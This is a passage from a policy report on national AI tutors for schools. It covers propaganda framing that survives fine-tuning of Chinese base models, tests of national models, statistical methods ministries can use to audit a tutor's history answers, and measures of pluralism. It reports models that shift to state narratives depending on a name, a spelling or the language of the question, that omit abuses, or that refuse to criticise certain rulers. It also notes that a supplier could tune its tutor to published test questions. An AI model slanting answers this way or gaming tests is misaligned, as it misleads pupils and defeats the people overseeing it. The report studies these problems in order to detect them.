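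The computing for a new national model costs a thousand or more times as much as the computing to retrain a foreign one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6ND calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word fragments the model learns from. A new model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If one chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $11 million. Continuing the training of an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion fragments would take about 2,900 chip-hours and cost about $7,300.

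Staff, data and failed attempts add a lot to both figures, especially the smaller one. Japan's industry ministry has given Abeja, one of the companies that retrain Qwen, 100 million yen (about $647,000) to develop new models. $11 million would not buy a rival to the best American systems, which Albergotti says only the United States and China can build.

Retraining is therefore the obvious compromise, and the base model is often Chinese. In the first half of 2025, developers used Qwen for 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 Japanese models built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. Qwen was attractive because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use. Some of the 19 were registered in Japanese government projects as "domestic base models". Ito and Takaguchi think this label requires caution.

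### Chinese framing that survived retraining

The most detailed evidence on what retraining leaves behind comes from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. *Guided Intelligence*, its February 2026 study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of Chinese information guidance.

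They distinguished two forms of guidance. "Hard propaganda" states the government's position briefly and firmly in official phrases, such as that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. "Soft propaganda" looks like an ordinary answer but frames the subject with facts and wording that favour the government, for example by grouping all criticism of China under one heading and following it with the official reply. A pupil is much less likely to notice soft propaganda.

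A retrained model can return to its old framing after a small change in the prompt. Abeja, a Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, retrained a small Qwen2.5 model on Japanese text. Researchers asked the model in Japanese about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. When they used only the Japanese name, they got an answer acknowledging that Japan occupies the islands. Adding the Chinese name produced the claim that the islands had been inalienable Chinese territory since ancient times. A Japanese pupil could easily type both names, since a good textbook would mention the Chinese one.

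On human rights in Xinjiang, Abeja's model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. It also answered a Japanese-language question in Chinese. In one reply it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".

NurAI had much more support. Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company that runs online government services, built it on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. The company markets it as aligned with Islamic law, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised it at its launch in August 2025. When Colville and colleagues asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", the answer was balanced, but misspelling "its" as "it's" produced the claim that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Questions in Chinese also brought out DeepSeek's original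 behaviour.

One possible explanation is that retraining teaches a model new answers to typical questions without erasing the old ones, so a question unlike the new examples can still produce the old answer. This would also fit Abeja's result, because the Chinese name for the islands probably occurs mostly in Chinese sources. The tests don't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a ministry that tried only well-written questions could miss the problem, because pupils often make spelling mistakes.

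NurAI's answers also changed with the language. On some sensitive questions, it gave official Chinese statements in English and more balanced answers in Malay and Indonesian. On China's international reputation, however, its answers in Malay and Indonesian were entirely positive. It assigned a disputed area to China, Malaysia or Indonesia depending on the language of the question. On China's human rights record, it listed accusations alongside Chinese Foreign Ministry statements, and the only visible sources were two Indonesian newspapers that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. So retrieval can correct a foreign framing, but it can also introduce one if nobody checks where the articles come from.

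The study is qualitative, so it can show that guidance survives retraining but not how often pupils would meet it. The researchers asked a question three times only if they had reasonable doubts about the first answer, and they judged the answers themselves. "Completely free" is also a strict standard, since a model fails it by giving a single guided answer. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations, paid for the work, though the researchers take responsibility for the conclusions. Their cases mostly concern Xinjiang, Taiwan, religion and China's reputation, so they offer little evidence of how a retrained Qwen would describe the Soviet annexation of Estonia.

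### Retraining that worked, at least partly

Ito and Takaguchi's quantitative study is more encouraging. They asked 25 models 300 questions each and counted the answers containing set phrases of refusal or hedging, such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". The questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to test models against China's rules.

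| Models | Answers with refusal or hedging phrases (%) |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7 |
| Japanese model A, built on Qwen | 0 |
| Japanese model B, built on Qwen | 0 |
| Japanese model C, built on Qwen | 11.0 |
| Japanese model D, built on Qwen | 35.7 |
| 4 American Llama models, average | 5.8 |

Two of the four Japanese models had no refusals or hedges, and when Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers, they confirmed that much of the Chinese political content was gone. Model D was close to the Chinese average. One of its answers called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". The developers of all four models had continued the training with Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain why two of the models changed so much more than the others, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

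A refusal rate is a rough measure of guidance. Many of the questions asked for help with things like spreading false information, which a careful model from any country might decline, and one Llama model refused 21.3 per cent of them. A model can also give a slanted answer without using any of the listed phrases. The researchers asked in Chinese, limited answers to 100 tokens (word fragments) and tested models from 2025 or earlier. The results may therefore not predict what a Japanese pupil would read now.

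*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two methods that reduced refusals in DeepSeek-R1. Some developers fine-tuned the model on factual answers to questions it had previously refused. Others found the parameters most closely linked to censorship and edited or removed them. Both methods mostly preserved the models' other abilities. The paper concludes that censorship in R1 is neither a superficial layer that is easy to remove nor a permanent part of the model.

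But refusals are easier to remove than omissions or guided answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refuses outright and more often leaves out critical or evaluative material. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek edited to stop refusing still gave guided answers. A developer who checks only whether the model will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

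Retrieval may reduce the bias that remains. Colville and colleagues compared Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking without internet access to the company's online version, which can search the web. Without access, the model's answers followed the Chinese government's line on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The online version gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch, but a filter cut off other answers partway through. Moonshot had also given the online version additional training, so web access may not explain the whole difference. A ministry with its own servers and a good collection of history texts could try retrieval without the filter.

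The choice of base model also matters a great deal. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 censored only about 13 per cent of 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored. Qwen3 refused questions that the older Qwen2.5 had answered. A developer who updates to a newer base model to improve a tutor's mathematics could therefore introduce guidance that was absent before, and would have to repeat any retraining and the checks. A ministry with a small budget might also want to compress a retrained model to run on cheaper computers, but compression has sometimes brought censorship back.

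### National models and national knowledge

Ha Jung-woo argues for a Korean model on the assumption that it would understand Korea better than a foreign one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested this assumption in six languages, with 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams, and covered history, traditions, geography and popular culture. The table compares some of the national models with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

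| Language of the questions | National model | Its score (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o in its own language. The Thai model is a retrained version of a small Llama model, so comparing it with GPT-4o is hardly fair, but a small model is often all a country can afford. A Nordic model built on Llama also scored well below three larger foreign models on questions about Norway. Chae and colleagues found that sovereign models often lacked basic safety protections, a serious drawback in a tool for children.

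All these models date from 2024. The gap may since have changed in either direction, though Ha still saw one in August 2026.

Newer research gives national models some support. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on 13 languages. They asked questions about local culture and questions that need no local knowledge, both in English and in the local language. Models did worse in the local language on the general questions, which shows how much weaker they are in that language. After the researchers subtracted this weakness from the difference on cultural questions, the local language had an advantage in 98 per cent of cases, meaning that it gave better access to local knowledge than the raw scores suggested.

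This hidden advantage was larger for models from the region, by 0.60 for Emirati models in Arabic and 0.70 for Chinese models in Chinese. On this logarithmic scale, an increase of 0.60 would raise the chance of a right answer from 50 per cent to about 65 per cent. The measure compares each model with itself in English, so the result does not mean that an Emirati model knows more about the Emirates than GPT-5.4 does. A national model that was unusually poor at answering cultural questions in English would also score well.

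A model can pass a country's citizenship test and still describe a war as a neighbouring country does. Tests on disputed events provide little evidence that a national model will reliably give the national account. Russia's GigaChat leaned towards the American account when questioned in English, while Alice, also Russian, mostly endorsed Russian propaganda when questioned in Russian. The tests differed, but the two Russian companies seem to have made very different models. A ministry would therefore learn more from how a developer trained its model than from the developer's nationality.

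Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION project set out to represent the languages and cultures of South-East Asia. One recent version is a retrained copy of Qwen3, a Chinese model. When Colville and colleagues tested a compressed copy of this version, it reproduced Chinese propaganda in some languages but not in others. Retraining may well have improved the model's knowledge of the region, but a ministry that chose it for cultural reasons would still need to check what it retained from Qwen3.

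### A version of ChatGPT for the UAE

The ChatGPT proposed for the United Arab Emirates government would show how far an American supplier will adapt a model for a government that restricts political speech. Albergotti's sources expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and possibly to have content restrictions. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, chairs G42, OpenAI's partner in the work.

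The request would be technically easy to meet, since even a short instruction made models favour one country's account in Salnikov and colleagues' "patriot" experiment. Whether OpenAI would agree to it is uncertain, because its rule on the balance of facts may not cover a government's version. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also exempts localisation that "relates to legal compliance" from its limits. A government can pass a law requiring the answer it wants, although OpenAI has promised to tell ChatGPT users when a law makes it leave something out.

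OpenAI has commercial reasons to be accommodating. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 while the company was seeking more money from Middle Eastern investors. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that the agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education. There is no public information on whether any of them uses the adapted model, and its release does not appear to have been announced.

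For now, Emirati schools can use the ordinary products. The education ministry has approved ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude for classrooms and requires pupils to verify the tools' answers, according to SceneNow's *Four AI Platforms Approved for Use in UAE Schools*. If the adapted version reached schools, anyone with access to both versions could compare their answers to the same questions about the monarchy or the war in Yemen. The comparison would show more about the limits of localisation than OpenAI's policy does.

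### A government's own omissions

The main objection to national models is that a government with full control of a model can use it to hide its own record. Colville and colleagues found some signs of this. They asked K2-Think, which a university in the UAE built on Qwen2.5, about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen. In English, the model gave the facts. In Arabic, it described the same information as unreliable, added that the government denied any wrongdoing, and recommended investigating the allegations "objectively". Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

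Neither case proves that a government gave an order, though pupils read the same answers either way. Waight and colleagues found that models answering in a country's national language favour its government more when its press is less free, so K2-Think could have picked up its caution from Arabic text. The Indian companies may have wanted to avoid trouble.

Leaving control with a foreign company doesn't reliably avoid the problem. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models, including American ones. The models were more likely to refuse to criticise leaders of countries that punish such criticism, even when the user appeared to be in Australia. Claude, for example, agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, according to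 ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The board could not establish why. A tutor might do better, since explaining history is a different task from writing a pamphlet.

National control still adds a risk, because a ministry has a motive to hide particular events and a company in San Francisco usually doesn't. Publishing the training data would reduce this risk somewhat. Waight and colleagues could count Chinese state articles in CulturaX only because that collection is open. If a ministry published the text behind its model, a minority's historians could search it and find, for instance, thousands of official articles about a deportation and hardly any accounts by the people deported. A national project can publish its training data, as Switzerland's did for Apertus, a model released in 2025 by two public universities and the national supercomputing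 centre.

Open training data wouldn't expose everything, though. A government could train a model on a complete archive, then use a few hundred fine-tuning examples to teach it to avoid discussing one massacre. It would need to publish those examples too, along with the system prompt and the list of texts for retrieval. Publishing the model's parameters also helps, because outsiders can then test the model without permission. Colville and colleagues could examine K2-Think, Abeja's model and SEA-LION this way, but NurAI is closed, so they had to rely on the company's own service.

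Pupils and parents should also be able to find out which base model a developer has retrained. The licences of many Chinese models don't require developers to disclose this, and Colville and colleagues want the EU to make disclosure compulsory. They also point out that the EU's AI Act places heavier legal duties on a company that substantially retrains or rebrands a model than on one that merely offers it to the public. This creates a perverse incentive for companies to save money by leaving a Chinese model's guidance in place.

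Someone also has to read what the government publishes and be able to object. An independent board could do this if the minister could not dismiss its members and it had the right to see the fine-tuning examples and publish its findings. Japan's textbook council would be too weak to copy because it only advises the minister, who decides. Historians from the country's minorities should have seats, since they are the most likely to notice omissions. The board would cost very little compared with the AI model, and voters would have good reason to distrust the tutor if the ministry refused to have one.

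These safeguards work only where the government accepts limits on its own power. Russia's education ministry would probably not appoint such a board, or would fill it with people who agree with the ministry. Pupils in a country like that may benefit when retraining is incomplete, as it was with Abeja's and NurAI's models. A government that retrains a foreign model can't be sure of removing every answer it dislikes. For example, an Emirati pupil who asked K2-Think about the prisons in English could still read what the Arabic answer played down.

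## How an adopting country can test a tutor itself

A ministry can learn how its tutor describes the past by questioning it, whichever model it runs on. Published research is a poor substitute because it mostly covers general models, not school tutors. A ministry or an independent board could test the finished product in a few months, using ordinary survey statistics and methods that official testers already use for other purposes.

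### Asking the questions

The testers first need a large pool of questions, perhaps 1,000, and should draw the test questions from it at random. This stops anyone from picking the questions most likely to make the tutor look good or bad. Some of the pool should come from the history and civics syllabus and from past exams. Other questions should cover disputes with neighbours and minorities, and people on each side should write them. In Estonia, for example, Russian-speaking teachers and pupils could suggest questions about the annexation of 1940 or the Soviet war memorial.

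Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run the closest official exercise, described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asia-Pacific countries, tested four models in English and a regional language. Each country's experts had agreed beforehand which kinds of bias mattered most there. They mostly chose stereotypes about gender, region and class, so the results are of little use for judging how models handle disputed history, but the same procedure would work for that.

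IMDA told the experts to write as ordinary users and not to trick the models. In 86 per cent of the cases that annotators accepted as biased, a single question had produced the bias. Testers should likewise log in with pupil accounts and type what pupils type, including spelling mistakes and loaded questions like "why did estonia join the ussr". They should start a new conversation for each question, so that one answer doesn't affect the next, and sometimes ask a follow-up. Native speakers should write a version of every question in each school language. In Estonia, testers should also ask in Russian, even though the app replies in Estonian.

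IMDA noticed that when a leading question forces a model to choose between two groups, the model might pick the one named first. Testers can check for this by reversing the order. IMDA wants future testers to avoid leading questions, but pupils often ask them, so a test of a tutor should include some and report those results separately.

### Scoring the answers

Raters should not know where an answer came from. IMDA used codenames for the models, and a ministry could go further by mixing in answers that historians have adapted from the national textbook. If raters call 30 per cent of the tutor's answers slanted, that is alarming when they say the same of only 5 per cent of the textbook answers, but not when they say it of 25 per cent. The testers should also include answers from the same model after telling it to write as a patriot of one country, because raters who don't notice that slant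 are unlikely to notice a milder one.

Omissions, accuracy and wording each need their own score. To score omissions, historians can agree on a checklist of facts an answer should include before anyone sees the tutor's answers. For the events of 1940, it might include the Soviet ultimatum, the arrival of troops and the rigged elections. To score accuracy, raters count false statements. Wording is the hardest to score, and a scale from strongly favourable to one side, through neutral, to strongly favourable to the other would suit it better than a yes or no. IMDA's annotators had only two options, "harmful" and "not harmful", and found it difficult to choose between them in borderline cases.

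The testers must also decide in advance which scores count as slanted and what the ministry will do about them. A tutor that denies a documented massacre needs correcting at once, even if it does so rarely. If a tutor uses loaded wording slightly more often than the textbook does, that might justify only a change to the system prompt.

### How many questions are enough

If a share p of the answers to n questions is judged slanted, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 30 per cent of the answers to 60 questions are judged slanted, the margin is about 12 percentage points, so the true share for the whole pool could plausibly be from 18 to 42 per cent. With 300 questions, the margin is about 5 points.

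Asking the same 60 questions five times also produces 300 answers, but the result is less precise. A tutor that gives a slanted account of the 1940 elections will probably do so all five times, and the four extra answers reveal almost nothing about how it describes the deportations. If ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between questions, and k is the number of answers to each question, the margin of error becomes 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)). Repeating the questions more times shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/k term. The table assumes that p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.6.

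| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 11.6 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 9.6 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 5.2 |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 4.3 |

A tester who treated five answers to each of 60 questions as 300 independent answers would report a margin of error of 5.2 points instead of 9.6, making it 46 per cent too small. Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that standard errors in typical AI evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for such calculations, warns that the correct standard error can be over three times the usual one when testers ask the same question repeatedly.

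Repeats are still useful, because two pupils who ask the same thing may get different answers. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 introduction to evaluation statistics from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. If a ministry cares only about 60 particular questions, such as those on a compulsory exam topic, asking each one five times would reduce the margin to about 3 points. But pupils will ask many other questions, and repeats can't show how the tutor answers those.

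Questions about the same dispute also tend to get similar answers. If the 300 questions covered ten disputes, with 30 questions on each and a correlation of 0.05 between answers on the same dispute, the margin would rise from 5 to 8 points. Asking a few questions about each of many disputes would keep the margin smaller.

To compare two languages, testers should ask the same questions in both and compare the answers question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing models. Suppose raters judge 30 per cent of answers slanted in Estonian and 40 per cent in Russian. With 300 questions, comparing the two totals gives a difference of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. If 5 per cent of the questions produce a slanted answer only in Estonian and 15 per cent only in Russian, comparing question by question reduces the margin to about 5.

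This testing takes a manageable amount of work. Asking 300 questions twice in each of two languages produces 1,200 answers. If four raters each spend three minutes on every answer, they need 240 hours in total, or six weeks of full-time work for one person.

### Reporting disagreement among raters

Testers should publish each group's results separately, because an average can hide the difference between them. If Estonian-speaking raters call 20 per cent of the answers slanted and Russian-speaking raters call 40 per cent slanted, the average of 30 per cent describes neither group's view. The testers should also report the direction of the slant each group saw and the answers on which the groups differed most. An answer that both groups call slanted probably needs rewriting. If only one group objects, the groups disagree about framing, and the ministry may have to explain that dispute to pupils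 instead of trying to remove it.

Raw agreement between raters can be misleadingly high because some of it happens by chance. Two raters who each call 30 per cent of the answers slanted would agree on 58 per cent of them by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). If they agree on 79 per cent, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

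In IMDA's headline figures, annotators upheld 49.2 per cent of the experts' complaints about answers in English and 67.2 per cent of those about answers in regional languages. IMDA takes the gap as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that other factors affected it. The figures are shares of complaints, not of all answers, so they measure agreement between experts and annotators as much as bias in the models. People connected with IMDA scored the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language, so the English annotators may simply have been stricter about upholding complaints.

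### Updates, access and pupils' privacy

The tutor may change soon after the test. AI Leap planned to make its app's behaviour more flexible and add Estonian curricula in the 2026–27 school year, according to a presentation by the programme's foundation, TI-Hüpe (2026). Results from last spring may not describe the app that pupils use now. A ministry could keep back 100 questions and ask them again after every update. It would first have to test the unchanged tutor twice to measure how much the score varies without an update, since *evalci* points out that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. If a fifth of the answers switched between slanted and not slanted, in either direction, the margin of error for 100 questions would be about 9 points, so this check would catch only large changes.

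Suppliers can also make testing difficult by limiting how many questions testers can ask, forbidding automated questions or not disclosing which model version is running. A ministry has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can demand test accounts identical to those of pupils and notice of every update. *Estonia’s education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (Kikkas and Saadjärv, 2026) describes how hard it is for schools to leave a large supplier once they depend on it. It also reports that Estonia has no uniform quality standards for educational technology and that schools don't have to follow the official guidelines.

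Estonian law largely prevents schools from reading pupils' conversations with a tutor, which would be the obvious way to learn what it tells them. Under the amendment that allowed the pupils' app to open, an application must not give school staff access to anything a pupil types that is unrelated to schoolwork. If it can't separate the two, as with a chatbot, it must not give them any access, according to the Riigikogu's explanatory memorandum, *Seletuskiri põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseaduse ning kutseõppeasutuse seaduse muutmise seadus* (2025). Minutes of the parliamentary committee that prepared the rule confirm that it covers every AI application used in schools, not only AI Leap's. Visak told GovInsider that the law treats the chats as private correspondence, which teachers can see only with the pupil's explicit consent. He also said that pupils use AI tools like diaries, which is a good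 reason for the rule.

The law restricts researchers less. Schools may process the data only for teaching, not for purposes such as training the application, but a footnote in the memorandum says that this doesn't exclude scientific research. Apolitical reports that the University of Tartu's trial already uses pupils' chat logs. Researchers with ethical approval could probably study framing in anonymised conversations, although the record would be incomplete because pupils can delete their chats. They could also tally the historical topics pupils ask about and the wording they use, so that testers could write realistic questions without reading anyone's chats.

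### What governments and suppliers test now

The United States has the most detailed purchase conditions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to include in new contracts for language models that the models be truthful, giving priority to "historical accuracy", and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for system prompts, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. An agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the conditions.

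These conditions cover federal agencies, not schools, but a foreign ministry could copy most of them. Estonia, for example, could ask OpenAI what it had changed to satisfy Washington. The main weakness is that the agency may see only the vendor's tests of its own model. An agreement between NIST and the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing should add some official testing before purchase.

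NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones. The rates were still fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it matched about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. A ministry that wants to track a tutor over several years should keep a core set of questions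 unchanged.

CAISI's more recent reports no longer seem to cover political narratives. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and the table of contents of its report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, lists no section on the subject. Singapore's focus has also shifted. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) involved 14 countries but tested whether applications leak private data, not whether they show cultural bias.

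Estonia may be closest to testing a tutor's history answers. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which ranked models on Russian propaganda in June, also tests them on Estonian language, culture and safety. TI-Hüpe's presentation describes plans to extend these tests to school subjects. If history is one of them and the institute tests the app itself, Estonia would have much of what it needs to check a tutor's history answers. Most schools can't do this testing themselves. Tes' *International schools are adopting AI at pace* (2026) reported in December that few international schools routinely assess the risks of the AI tools they use.

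OpenAI's own measures assess learning but not how a tutor frames history. When OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries, it promised research on how AI supports learning and affects teachers' productivity. The tools for this research, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), include measures of motivation, persistence, planning and recall. They also grade whether the pupil achieved the objective and whether the tutor followed good teaching practice. A pupil who accurately remembered a one-sided account of 1940 would get a good recall score. OpenAI wants education systems to define success for themselves, so Estonia could ask it to add a measure of framing.

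### The tester's own politics

Critics can object that whoever runs the test decides the result, and the American examples give them some support. The purchase conditions demand neutrality, but they carry out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which names the bias the government wants removed. CAISI's test counts only Chinese talking points, so a model that repeated every American one could get a perfect score. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and an Estonian minister could say the same about relying on ChatGPT.

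A mixed panel of raters is the most direct remedy. It works only if minority organisations choose their own raters and the board publishes each group's scores separately instead of taking a majority vote, which a small minority would always lose. The panel stops the ministry from presenting one group's wording as neutral, though it can't make its members agree on what to call the events of 1940.

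Foreign historians have less at stake and can check facts and omissions well. They are less useful for judging wording, because a loaded term in Estonian or Russian may look harmless in translation. Historians from an allied country may also share the ministry's assumptions. A board could have foreign historians write the checklists and local raters score the wording.

Publishing the questions, answers and scores is probably the most useful step, because critics can then rerun the test with their own raters, but a supplier can also adjust its tutor to the published questions. On tests DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was about eight months behind. NIST began a programme in July 2026 that keeps its test questions from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model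 Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A ministry could publish half its questions immediately and leave the other half with a university until the next test, so that neither the supplier nor the ministry could tamper with them.

If the ministry refuses to run a test, others can do much of it without permission. A newspaper or minority association could ask pupils to volunteer the answers the tutor gave them to 300 questions about the past, and recruit raters from both sides of the dispute to judge them. It wouldn't have access to the system prompt or the model version.

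## Rules requiring a tutor to present several accounts

If a panel of raters can't agree on what a tutor should call the events of 1940, the ministry could impose a pluralism requirement, a rule that the tutor must present the serious competing accounts of a disputed matter. The rule has to be specific to have much effect, since a general request for an unbiased answer barely changed models' choices in Salnikov and colleagues' test. It also has to define which accounts are serious, or it will protect people who deny massacres.

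### Three meanings of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

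Distributional pluralism suits opinion research better than lessons. If 80 per cent of a country believed one account of a war, a tutor would give that account to eight pupils in ten and another account to the other two, and none of them would necessarily learn that both exist. A good match with the whole population can also hide large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose the same answer. A model that swapped the two figures would still match the overall average of 50 per cent. In a bilingual country, a tutor with this error would attribute each community's view of the past to the other.

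Steerable pluralism is useful for particular exercises, such as a debate in which a pupil must argue the Soviet case for 1940. Models readily change their answers when told to take a side, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that the new answer may not represent that side faithfully. They would check whether the instruction brings the model closer to what people who hold the view say. A tutor that responded with crude slogans would differ greatly from its usual answer but be no closer to a Soviet historian's argument.

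For an ordinary question, a classroom tutor does best to give the range of reasonable answers, but history needs a different definition of "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. A government could therefore make a false account "reasonable" by persuading enough people to believe it. A history tutor should choose which accounts to present based on the evidence, and report separately how widely each is believed.

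### Measuring the range of accounts

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures. If H is the set of accounts that people have judged reasonable and M is the set of accounts in the model's answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Coverage is the share of all reasonable accounts that the tutor's answer includes. Validity is the share of accounts in the answer that are reasonable. A tester needs to measure both, because a tutor could get full coverage by listing every account, including the unreasonable ones.

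Few researchers have measured this kind of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that stated both a type of pluralism and whose views counted. Some papers combined these in more than one way, giving 38 combinations in total, of which 18 were distributional, 16 were steerable and 4 concerned the range of views. None of those 4 covered the range separately by country or social group. A ministry therefore has no published test to use for checking whether its tutor covers the accounts that both Romanians and Hungarians consider serious.

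*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed test of range, which asked about 1,200 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers sorted the ratings into groups of similar opinions, then calculated the share of groups that an answer represented well enough. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. The researchers also built an automated version, whose ranking of models correlates closely with the human one (0.88), so the test could be repeated cheaply after a model is updated.

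*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between these scores and political neutrality. Answers can sound neutral because they leave out views that people hold, so a ministry that checked only for a neutral tone might reward omissions. But the American test measures whether people feel represented, so an answer that made massacre deniers feel represented would score higher for it. The test would need to check answers against the evidence before anyone used it for history.

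The way a pupil asks a question can also reduce the number of accounts a tutor presents. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split people's written responses into separate claims and counted how many of those claims a model covered. Models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A pupil might easily begin a question with "my grandfather says the Soviets liberated us", so testers should ask each question both with and without an opening like this.

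Developers can train a model to present more views. An earlier method combined a base model with several community-specific models and needed another model to summarise their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model instead, which could suit a ministry with a modest budget. The ministry would still have to decide which accounts the training should reward.

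### One question, three answers

Suppose a pupil in Romania asks who lived in Transylvania first. A tutor that follows the usual Romanian account might reply:

> The Romanians were there first. They descend from the Dacians and from the Roman settlers who came after Rome conquered the region in 106, and they have lived there ever since. The Hungarians arrived almost eight centuries later.

The dates are right, but "they have lived there ever since" is the very point that historians dispute, and the pupil gets no sign of that. A tutor told to include every view might reply:

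> Some people say that the Romanians' ancestors were there first. Others say that the Romanians came after the Hungarians. Some say that Latin itself came from the Dacians, and others that the Hungarians descend from the Sumerians. It is up to you to decide.

The last two claims are fringe theories, but nothing in the answer distinguishes them from the others. A better answer separates what historians agree on from what they infer:

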